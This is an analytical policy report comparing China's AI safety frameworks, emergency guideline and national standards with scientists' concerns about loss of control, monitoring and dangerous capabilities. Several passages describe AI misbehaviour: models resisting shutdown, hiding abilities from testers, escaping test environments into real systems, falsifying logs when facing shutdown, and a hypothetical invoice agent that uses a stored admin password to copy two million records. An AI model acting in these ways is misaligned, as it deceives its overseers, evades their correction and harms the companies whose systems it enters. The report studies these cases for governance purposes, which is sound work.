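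The argument for taking the guideline seriously is that extending the existing cybersecurity system would be faster than building a separate one for AI incidents. A separate system would need legislation, trained staff and an agreed definition of an AI incident, which does not yet exist internationally. China's cybersecurity authorities already have people on duty at night, and companies already know whom to call. TC260 could add a category for agents that act outside their permissions by revising a guideline, and the last guideline took about nine months from draft to adoption. Concordia AI, more cautiously, expects the guideline to build capacity within companies and channels to regulators that could later be used for frontier risks.

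This argument is convincing about reporting channels but much weaker on detection, because an existing hotline is useless if a company's monitoring never registers the behaviour. Engineers would have to record an agent's actions as well as its words, and regulators would need staff who can tell a software bug from a model that deliberately evades a restriction. Companies may also hesitate to report near misses to CAC voluntarily, since it can punish them for the same failures. A revised guideline could solve some of these problems by calling for records of tool use, grading near misses separately and requiring companies to notify the underlying model's developer.

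For now, the guideline is best understood as an incident system for AI services, with limited means of detecting model misbehaviour. Its influence may still grow. In August 2026, China's industry ministry was among the sponsors of *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft on incidents in generative AI services at ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. If the draft becomes an international standard and follows the Chinese guideline, other countries could adopt the same categories, including their gap in coverage of agents.

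Better evidence would come from what the authorities do when something goes wrong. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses indicators of this kind, including whether emergency plans cover AI, how authorities handle anomalous behaviour, whether they review real incidents afterwards and whether they have acted on particular agent products. One published investigation of an agent that exceeded its permissions would be stronger evidence of oversight than another set of procedures.

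### The four-step test

The Chinese documents cover monitoring, logging and incident response using familiar terms, briefly in Framework 2.0 and in detail in the emergency guideline.

The IDAIS participants and TC260 both want companies to monitor AI systems in use and learn from failures. But the IDAIS participants want to know how a model behaves even when it has done no harm yet, while TC260 starts from damage to data, services and public order.

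The safeguards match better here than for the other three concepts. Real-time monitoring, reports to an authority, suspension of a service and shared databases all have counterparts in the Oxford or Venice statements. The main gap is that the guideline does not cover someone who runs a copy of an open-weight model privately, because it is written for companies that provide a service and can switch it off.

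Neither Framework 2.0 nor the emergency guideline creates an enforceable duty, but the guideline could still become quasi-binding. In a television interview reposted by the news site 杭州网, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but is a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. Regulators could treat the guideline the same way. Companies already have a legal duty to report serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI caused them. In the invoice case, that duty would cover the leak of two million records but probably not the blocked attempt.

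## Framework 3.0 of September 2026

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, one day short of a year after 2.0, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. CAC again guided the work, but the drafters seem to have changed. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of 2.0. CAC's announcement of 3.0 does not mention it and instead names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre.

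The English half of Framework 3.0 fills about 80 pages, compared with 27 for Framework 1.0. TC260 keeps the order of 2.0: principles, risks, technical measures, governance measures, and guidelines for each stage of a system's life. Two of the three appendices cover subjects that 2.0 introduced, the grading of risks and the principles of trustworthy AI. The third is a new framework for managing the risks of AI agents. It takes up nine pages in Chinese, more than the chapter on technical measures. In the English half, "secondary" and "derivative" risks are the same class, because the translators used both words for one Chinese term.

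### AI that improves itself

The loss-of-control scenario in Framework 2.0 began with a sudden leap in intelligence, which TC260 did not explain. The preface to Framework 3.0 describes a process that could produce such a leap. TC260 says AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

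This is bolder than the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. The report treated a sharp acceleration, driven by AI systems that speed up AI research, as one plausible course until 2030, along with steady progress and a slowdown. TC260 describes a trend that has already appeared. AI progressed rapidly in the seven months between the two texts, so TC260 may have had newer evidence, but it cites none.

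The preface calls for vigilance about self-improvement but does not propose a safeguard against it. A developer could check its own practice against the IDAIS red line on self-improvement without human approval, but not against this call. TC260 also puts the warning last, after two dangers it considers closer: automated cyberattacks that upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and security failures that spread from computer networks into the physical world.

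A second new emphasis is in the opening paragraph on principles, where TC260 commits to "actively" studying consensus guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. "Catastrophic" is the scientists' word, and it also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed. TC260 does not specify in that paragraph which risks count as catastrophic or who would have to agree on the guidelines. It names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, as a platform for international cooperation, so Beijing may prefer to negotiate the guidelines there, and the red lines could serve as a first draft.

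In the same paragraph, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority". It also wants regulators to use "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences. For the most capable systems, the IDAIS participants would instead have developers demonstrate safety first. A sandbox could still suit a new medical chatbot, whose mistakes a regulator can observe and correct. It is a poor fit for a catastrophic risk, because the first mistake may cause the catastrophe before a regulator can correct it.

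### The reworded principle on loss of control

Framework 3.0 keeps the title of the principle "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" but changes its content. In 2.0, the principle was about risks that threaten the survival and development of humanity. In 3.0, TC260 gives loss of control over the behaviour of AI agents as its example of a prominent risk. Human survival appears instead in the first principle, at the end of a list that starts with the lawful rights of the public, the public interest and national security. TC260 promises timely measures against risks to any of these.

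TC260 also changed the means listed in this principle. It removed value alignment, which 2.0 included, and now lists laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This wording is very close to that of Xi Jinping's July speech, as MIRI quotes it. The goal is still to keep AI under human control at all times.

The new wording may be more useful to the people who write standards, although one could see it as a retreat because the most serious danger no longer has its own principle. They can specify how to test whether an agent stays within its permissions, but nobody can write a test for a threat to human survival. Chinese authorities also already know how to organise monitoring and emergency response.

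The drawback is that *shikong* becomes a looser term. The owner of a misbehaving agent can usually switch it off, so most such incidents fall outside the scientists' definition. TC260 even uses the word for a single robot that malfunctions in a group of warehouse machines. The word's frequency in 3.0 therefore overstates the importance of *shikong* in the scientists' sense.

### From an outcome to a mechanism

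In Framework 3.0, TC260 adds a new entry on models whose behaviour departs from expectations. It includes deception, resistance to shutdown and a motive, all of which were missing from the scenario in Framework 2.0. According to the entry, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

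| | Framework 2.0 | New entry and preface in 3.0 | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A sudden leap in intelligence | Growing autonomy, with self-improvement as a longer-term worry | Growing capabilities, possibly sped up by AI research done by AI |
| What the system does | Gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | Gains permissions and resources, deceives testers, hides abilities, refuses instructions | Deceives, hacks, copies itself, recognises tests |
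| Why | No reason given | To complete a task or goal | Somebody built it to, or training gave it unintended goals |
| Status of the danger | Cannot be excluded | Already seen in individual models | Early signs in tests, with wide disagreement about the full scenario |

A model can seek more permissions and avoid being stopped without being conscious, because both make it more likely to finish its task. Bengio, Yao and others made a similar argument in *Science* in 2024. In the entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 also cites insufficient alignment during training, which causes a model to fail to internalise safety rules.

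The two accounts still differ on where the goal comes from. In TC260's entry, the goal can be legitimate, and the problem is the means the model chooses. The *Science* article also covers models that acquire goals nobody wanted. Tighter permissions and better isolation are good remedies for the first problem but less reliable against the second, because the model would keep looking for other ways to pursue its goal.

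TC260 also reclassified the danger. Framework 2.0 listed it among the derivative risks, together with long-term effects on society. The new entry in 3.0 is an inherent risk, a defect of the model itself, alongside made-up answers, so developers now have to treat it as a technical problem. However, the introduction to the risk chapter still counts AI breaking away from human control as a derivative risk, and neither the new entry nor its box describes how today's faults could add up to such an escape. 3.0 therefore explains how a model could misbehave, but only partly explains how humans could irreversibly lose control of it.

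### The evidence in the box

The box gives three examples. Some models kept working after users had told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In the third example, a model broke out of its isolated test environment to improve its score and intruded into a real external system. TC260 concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for controlling AI systems, interrupting them and relying on safety evaluations.

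The last of these problems affects TC260's own safeguards. In 2.0, TC260 asked developers to test regularly for loss-of-control risk, but such tests can miss abilities that a model hides. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns of nearly the same problem. Models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

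They support it differently. The box attributes its examples to *yejie xiangguan baodao* (业界相关报道), "relevant industry reports", and *baodao* normally means press coverage rather than research. It names no model, company or study. A second box, on cyberattacks, refers just as vaguely to "relevant research and tests". The preface mentions only Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 as the basis of the new edition. Neither the preface nor the box on unexpected behaviour cites the *International AI Safety Report* or any other scientific assessment.

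The missing references make it hard to judge how serious each example is. Researchers usually study resistance to shutdown in staged experiments, in which they give a model a task and then announce that they will turn it off, whereas an intrusion into a real company's computers is an accident that harms the company. The box lists the examples together, so a reader who does not already know the cases cannot tell which were staged.

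The intrusion closely resembles the incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. In that incident, AI agents gained access to the internet and entered another party's systems, according to Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. TC260 had published its box a week earlier, so it cannot have relied on the panel's assessment.

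Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. They argue that talk of losing control makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and distracts from ordinary liability. The objection applies to TC260's first box, where TC260 describes wrongdoing only by models. It applies less to the second, where TC260 explains that a model's faulty reasoning can turn into a real attack when behavioural limits, isolation and live monitoring are inadequate. Whoever develops or runs the system is responsible for all three safeguards. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be at fault for a weak test environment while the model that exploited it is still dangerous.

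### Cyberattacks without an attacker

Framework 1.0 already mentioned criminals who use AI to automate cyberattacks. In 3.0, TC260 makes cybersecurity a separate class of application risk, with three entries. The first is the spread of attack capabilities, since people can now start a complex attack with instructions in everyday language. This is similar to the scientists' idea of marginal risk because it concerns how much easier AI makes an attack for someone without the skills.

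The second entry concerns defence. Many security products recognise attacks by fixed rules or by samples of earlier attacks, and an AI system that changes its approach each time may evade these products. TC260 adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of cybersecurity capabilities, presumably between countries. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, but TC260 is more pessimistic, at least about traditional methods of defence.

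In the third entry, an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, decides by itself to attack and carries out the attack. In severe cases, TC260 expects large incidents without warning. According to the February 2026 report, no fully autonomous attacks were known to have occurred in the real world. In September, TC260 wrote that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

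This entry is the clearest example of a mechanism in 3.0. TC260 names the abilities involved (writing code and planning over many steps), the permissions that make them dangerous (access to networks, programs and files) and the protections whose failure lets the attack happen. A company can act on each of these, for example by giving a coding agent no internet access or having a person approve every new connection.

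Some of 3.0 is further from the scientists' concerns. TC260 also lists, among the inherent risks, countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. This is serious for Chinese companies, but it is a matter of trade policy, and the *International AI Safety Report* would not count it as a risk from AI.

### Agents

The agent that copied two million customer records in order to process an invoice did not fit any category of TC260's 2025 emergency guideline well. Framework 3.0 has several that fit. TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups:

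- Identity and permissions, such as stolen passwords or an agent with more access than it needs
- Reasoning and planning, when an agent misunderstands its task, strays from the planned path or has its goal hijacked
- The use of tools, when an outside program or service returns false data
- Memory, which can be wrong, stolen or deliberately contaminated

Most of these are familiar computer security problems applied to a new kind of software, and they typically involve an outside attacker or a careless administrator. In the invoice agent's case, nobody attacked the system or gave the agent a bad instruction. Its owner might file the incident under identity and permissions, because a password was stored in a settings file. But the agent's decision to use that password belongs under behaviour that departs from expectations, and its search of a database it wasn't authorised to access could count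 as an autonomous attack.

The choice of class affects the remedy because TC260 matches its measures to classes of risk. If the owner classifies the incident as a permissions problem, the remedy is to remove the password, which protects one company. If the owner classifies it as a fault in the model, the model's developer would be responsible for the remedy, which would protect all the developer's customers. Incident reports would be more useful if companies could assign one event to several classes.

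TC260's appendix on managing agents appeared two months after the ten principles on agents that accompanied the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Both sides are interested in agents for the same reason. According to the February 2026 report, agents carry higher risks because they act by themselves, which gives people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. Interruptibility is one of the ten Singapore principles and one of the three properties that TC260 describes as under threat in its box on unexpected behaviour.

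The legal scholar Wen Yuheng considers the attention to agents the main change in the new edition. Wen told state television, in an interview published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025. Agents' actions in virtual space now affect the real world. Wen therefore sees a "structural shift" in governance, which also explains the separate class for embodied AI, such as robots in factories, hospitals or homes.

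### Grades and tests

TC260 changed how it grades risks much less than how it describes them. Its principle on risk-oriented governance still bases grades on the three factors from Framework 2.0: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. The list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so an assessor could add other factors, but the principle does not mention dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with weapons.

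This is surprising in a document that describes those capabilities so well elsewhere. As in 2.0, a small number of users could lower the grade of a very capable model. TC260 kept scale as a separate factor, although its draft grading standard had dropped it two months earlier. Either TC260 did not coordinate the two texts, or it has not settled the question. An assessor following both would have to decide how much the number of users should count.

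State media emphasised that safeguards should match the grade. CCTV News interviewed an official from each of the two organisations named as drafters in CAC's announcement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This is close to the outside audits that the IDAIS participants demanded in Oxford, and goes considerably further than the self-testing in Framework 2.0.

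Li spoke as if the system already existed, but Wang Zhiwei of CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre said in the same report that regular professional testing was still urgently needed in areas such as contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. All are worth testing, but none concerns a model that hides its abilities, which TC260 itself describes as a problem for safety evaluation. An inspector who used a fixed set of questions could pass such a model at all three layers. Li's call for tests that change with the technology is more promising, because an unfamiliar test may be harder for a model to recognise.

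The new framework still doesn't require anyone to run these tests. Regulators use it as a yardstick, and Wen says companies also have a commercial incentive to follow it because customers will trust them more. That incentive works best for faults that customers can notice. They may not notice that a model performs badly on purpose in a safety test, because it may still work very well for them.

### Reactions at home and abroad

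Framework 3.0 appeared during an argument about whether to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just proposed pacing the development of the most advanced models worldwide, with China's cooperation. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". An analyst at the research group Omdia explained that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

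TC260, a committee guided by the Chinese government, warned of self-improving AI in the same month as the foreign ministry's answer. The two are compatible because nothing in the framework's preface or principles commits China to slowing down. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and the framework fits this description. TC260 accepts much of the scientists' account of how models misbehave, and concludes that developers and regulators need better controls. Many of the scientists would add that development may have to wait until those controls work. The foreign ministry was also responding to an American company with commercial interests, so the ministry's answer is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think about the danger itself.

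Foreign observers paid most attention to the preface and the diplomatic context. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, read the warning about a self-accelerating trend as a sign that Beijing acknowledges the risks. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* led its 23 September issue with what the framework revealed ahead of Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump. Sheehan and Singer had concluded that the series was written for a domestic audience, but by the third edition foreigners were also reading it for signals from Beijing.

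At that meeting, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for discussing incidents, according to the White House statement that Lee cites. Neither agreed to slow anything down. Thorbecke wants the two countries to go further by easing the race and letting companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. For the official channel to work, each side has to know which incidents to report. TC260's box at least gives Chinese officials a published list of candidates: a model refusing to shut down, hiding its abilities from testers, or breaking into somebody else's system.

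## National standards

TC260, which wrote the framework, also writes national standards on AI safety, and these show which of the framework's warnings it has turned into requirements. A standard's number begins with GB if it is mandatory, GB/T if it is recommended, and GB/Z if it is a guidance document, which carries even less weight.

Of the four concepts, monitoring after release is the most developed in the national standards. Companies also follow a standard for testing, but they test for forbidden content rather than dangerous capabilities. The standards have no separate category for weapons knowledge. Plans for rules on AI agents come closest to covering loss of control.

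### The roadmap of January 2025

TC260 drafted the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) as its plan for implementing Framework 1.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), the committee took comments from 26 January to 21 February 2025. An annex maps the plan to the risks in Framework 1.0.

Concordia AI found several frontier topics in the plan. TC260 had already approved or begun standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It also planned new ones on loss of control, alignment, test benchmarks, risk assessment, agents, multimodal models and guardrails. For loss of control, Concordia AI named one proposed standard, the "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", but could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

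SESEC counted 16 documents that TC260 had published by then and eight in development. The total of 24 matches Concordia AI's figure for current and future standards in the plan. If both counted the same documents, the plan included the new frontier topics, but probably nobody was developing standards for them.

The main source on what became of these topics is an agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the "standards week" TC260 opened on 31 March 2026. It lists the projects of WG9, the committee's new working group on AI security.

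| Topic in the 2025 plan | What had followed by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents | Several documents, including a mandatory standard in preparation |
| Risk assessment | A draft standard on grading AI applications |
| Test benchmarks | A draft method for assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities |
| Loss of control, alignment, guardrails, multimodal models | No project with such a title on WG9's agenda |

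WG9 was working on government use of large models, humanlike chatbots, code generation, the protection of minors and the detection of AI-generated content. SESEC lists no WG9 project on loss of control. Such a project would probably have appeared, because SESEC marks its lists for two other working groups as partial but not its list for WG9. However, absence from one agenda does not prove that TC260 has dropped the topic, and a project with a general title could contain a relevant clause.

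A separate state-led effort to build a safety benchmark for large models began in summer 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists data leaks and hallucinations (made-up answers) among the concerns behind it.

The industry ministry has its own standards committee, which published a plan in March 2025. Concordia AI reports that the plan covers interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output), risk classification and agent safety, and allows two to three years to finish the work. Those deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to call the plan a failure. But the committee mainly writes industry standards, which rank below national ones.

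### What a chatbot has to pass

China's first national standards on the security of generative AI came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. There are three:

- GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers a service as a whole.
- GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the data that developers train models on.
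- GB/T 45674, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers the labelling of examples for training.

Translators alternate between "safety" and "security" because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both.

All three are recommended standards, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) describes them as requirements in practice. Companies registering a generative AI service must submit material such as their keyword library and test questions, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 says the document supports registration and testing. That standard is therefore quasi-binding, although CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

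An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, a provider needs a minimum number of test questions.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets | 20 |
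| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on the first two groups. The full question set must contain at least 2,000, so a provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The provider must also update the set every month.

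An assessor draws at least 1,000 of these questions and has people check the model's answers, then draws at least 1,000 for an automatic check. In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's answers before the provider filters them.

Two more sets, each of at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

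Similar percentages apply to training data. Before collecting data from a source, a provider samples it, and must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In the later assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. For annotation, according to Concordia AI, the drafters set a minimum of 200 examples per risk for fine-tuning but cut the required share of safety annotations from 30 per cent to 3 per cent.

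The duties after release are closer to what the scientists want. Providers must continuously monitor user inputs for attacks, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, accept complaints and prepare emergency measures. They must also have a procedure for repeating their internal safety assessment after an important update. These duties put post-deployment monitoring in a quasi-binding text, but the staff mostly monitor the quality and safety of content, which leaves the same gap for agents as in the emergency guideline.

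The drafters also added rules for models that run on a user's device. These models need a built-in keyword-based content check, and their providers must issue security patches. Concordia AI thinks the rules may become relevant to some open-source models but does not see how regulators would enforce them.

### What the tests leave out

The 31 risks do not include weapons knowledge, deception, self-replication or loss of control. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promotion of terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws", but providers do not have to test whether their models will give such instructions, and all 50 test questions on terrorism could be about propaganda.

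Adding such questions would help, but the pass mark would also have to change. A failure rate of 10 per cent may be tolerable for insults, because filters catch many of those failures, but a person looking for weapons instructions can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. The tests also don't measure capabilities, so a very dangerous model can pass by refusing reliably.

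Sampling training data has a similar weakness. It works for common content, such as pornography, but if one document in a million explained how to make a nerve agent, a sample of 4,000 would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one.

TC260's preferred safeguard is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, which it recommended in Framework 1.0, seven months before GB/T 45652 came out. The standard would have been an obvious place to include this safeguard, but according to Concordia AI, developers who follow the standard filter their data for the same 31 risks.

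The scientists' concerns did appear in the technical document that GB/T 45654 grew out of, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published on 29 February 2024. In it, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

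In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on behalf of Concordia AI, Ng pointed out that the document contained no concrete tests for these risks. The draft national standard of May 2024 omitted the passage. The final version also omitted it, even though TC260 had described the same risks in Framework 1.0 after the draft was released.

GB/T 45654 leaves out frontier risks, but its drafters are unlikely to have overlooked them. Fudan University helped to write the standard, and the list of main drafters includes a Yang Min, very probably the dean of computer science at Fudan. Yang led a 2025 study that tested whether models behave more safely when they recognise an evaluation, and found that more capable models do so more often. The list also includes a Wang Yingchun, apparently the researcher who later praised the principle on loss of control in Framework 2.0.

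### Labels in under six months

Labelling of AI-generated content moved much faster. TC260 proposed it in Framework 1.0 in September 2024. By 28 February 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation had issued a mandatory standard, GB 45438, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The standard came out one week after TC260 stopped taking comments on its roadmap and took effect on 1 September. In January, SESEC had counted one mandatory AI standard in development, presumably this one.

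The drafters had an earlier TC260 practice guide on labelling to build on. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists the guide, whose number dates it to 2023. Companies could therefore try out the method before it became compulsory, and development took longer than the dates of the framework and the standard suggest.

Labels are also easy to check. An inspector can see whether a video carries a visible label, and software can look for the hidden one. Neither check requires understanding the model that made the video. GB 45438 includes sample labels for different kinds of content, so companies can copy them. Labeling does not delay a product or stop a developer from publishing a model.

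A capability threshold is harder to standardise than labelling because it has no earlier Chinese standard to build on, experts disagree about the tests, and a bad result could keep an expensive model off the market. But ease of inspection can't fully explain how quickly labelling was standardised, because labelling also served regulators' existing aim of controlling what circulates online.

### The working group and its report on agents

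The three generative AI standards came out five months before Framework 2.0, so they can't show whether the framework's principle on loss of control had any effect. The work on agents is a better test because most of it came after the framework.

TC260 made agents one of six priorities for AI safety standards in its 2026 work plan. Interest grew after Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued a series of warnings prompted by OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. TC260 released a technical report on agents during the standards week. Zhou Bowen, who later served on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, spoke at the opening session about the prospects for AI security standards.

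Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report on agent safety, evidently the same one. TC260 divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action. It identifies 11 security threats across these areas and gives countermeasures for each. Most are problems that companies already face, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems.

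Two of the countermeasures go further. "Behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" presumably limit what an agent may do without asking, and "system intervention mechanisms" let people step in while it is working. Concordia AI interprets both as reflecting some concern about loss of human control. But they are also ordinary precautions for any software that can spend money or delete files, so they are weak evidence of what the drafters feared. The rules may have the same practical effect whatever their purpose, since the invoice agent would have needed permission before using the administrator's password.

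TC260 proposes eight standards in the report and wants six of them within one or two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first. Others cover testing, connections and cooperation between agents, and the classification of applications. Concordia AI, which works on frontier risks, has since joined WG9 and so has a say in how the group carries out these plans.

### The drafts of 2026

By the end of July 2026, Chinese authorities had four documents on agents under way or finished.

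| Document | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Agent interconnection series, GB/Z 185-2026 | Issued | Guidance |
| Practice guideline on deploying and using agents | Released on 1 July | Advice |
| Security requirements for interactions between agents | Draft, open for comment from 29 July | Recommendations to providers |
| General security requirements for agent applications | Project approved on 27 June | Mandatory once issued |

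The interconnection series has eight parts, which cover subjects such as identity codes, how agents find one another and how they use tools (Ma, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). The aim is to cut costs and improve security so that more companies adopt agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). An identity code helps an investigator find out which agent acted and who runs it, but it does not make the agent behave well.

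The practice guideline is advice for people and organisations on how to assess, deploy, operate and retire agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft standard on agent interactions covers identity checks, access control and secure communication, both between agents and with outside tools.

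The most important is the mandatory standard for AI agent applications. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists it first among 29 approved mandatory projects, most of them on subjects such as woodworking machines, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The drafters have 18 months, the longest period for any project on the list, so the standard is due around the end of 2027. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC lead the work. WG9 had a draft with the same English title on its agenda in March, so a text probably existed three months before the approval.

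Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) attributes the project to the spread of AI risks from what a system says to what it does by itself. It lists information leaks, permissions out of control, misuse of tools and deviation from intent. The Chinese phrase for permissions out of control contains *shikong*, again in the looser sense. Deviation from intent is closer to the scientists' concern, if the drafters use the term to cover agents that choose forbidden means to complete a task.

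According to the same article, the standard will provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. An agent could therefore have to pass a test of its behaviour to enter the market, which would be the strongest safeguard of this kind in any of the Chinese standards. The article also presents the project as a way to gain influence over international rules on agents, and the notice provides for an English version from the start. Competition over standards may have sped up the work as much as safety concerns did.

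The project covers only agents offered to the public. It would exclude the invoice agent if the software company had built it only for its own staff, and it would exclude an experimental agent inside a developer's laboratory. The drafters could still widen the scope, but the project as approved does more to protect customers than to protect against unreleased models.

### Too hard to measure or too low a priority

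One explanation for the gap is that nobody can yet measure frontier risks well enough to set a standard. Two inspectors who apply the same standard to the same product should get the same result. Counting forbidden answers is nearly that consistent, but tests for deception and thresholds for dangerous capabilities are not yet. A mandatory standard with a bad threshold could block harmless models or certify dangerous ones.

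GB/T 45654 sets numerical thresholds for only some of its requirements. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden features that an attacker can trigger, and must deal with any they find. This requirement has no pass rate, and an assessor reviews the provider's method and records. The standard could have treated dangerous capabilities the same way, by requiring developers to test for them, record the results and explain what they did about them.

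Chinese researchers have also made progress on measuring misbehaviour by AI agents. Concordia AI summarises a study from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that put agents in situations where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight of the ten models tested misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Some falsified logs when they seemed about to be shut down. The researchers designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use. But a company that helped to run such tests now leads the drafting of the mandatory agent standard, and could propose including a version of them.

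The other explanation is that frontier risks are a lower priority than content control. GB/T 45654 supports this explanation because it requires providers to keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for the other risks. The draft training-data standard also supports it, since its idea of safety includes political censorship, according to the translators' note in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. So does the deletion of the 2024 passage on long-term risks. That passage required providers only to pay attention to the risks, not to measure them, so difficulty of measurement does not explain why it was deleted.

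Content control is also only a partial explanation. GB/T 45654 applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion, so it naturally concentrates on what those services tell people. The next mandatory standard covers what AI agents do, and forbidden content is a minor issue there.

The difficulty of measurement is a good explanation for leaving out loss of control, but low priority is a more convincing explanation for leaving out weapons knowledge. Fifty questions on chemical and biological weapons would fit the existing format, and even a crude test of whether models refuse to answer them would be better than none.

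That priority seems to depend as much on whether a danger is already visible in products as on politics. Agents quickly became a higher priority once OpenClaw gave the authorities a visible danger to warn about. A serious incident might also raise the priority of weapons knowledge, and regulators could respond without a new system. Ng points out that they could ask developers to include biological weapons in the safety assessment they already submit at registration.

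## Laws and regulations

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, State Council regulations, local regulations and government rules can create penalties. TC260 therefore cannot attach fines to its framework or to a recommended standard. Several binding texts on AI were in force by autumn 2026, but none requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, guard against loss of control or withhold the weights of dangerous models. Monitoring after release comes closest to being required, because chatbot providers must by law act on illegal content.

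| Binding text | Date | Who has a duty | Nearest of the four concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Providers of public services | Monitoring, mainly of content |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | The state | Monitoring and evaluation, in general terms |
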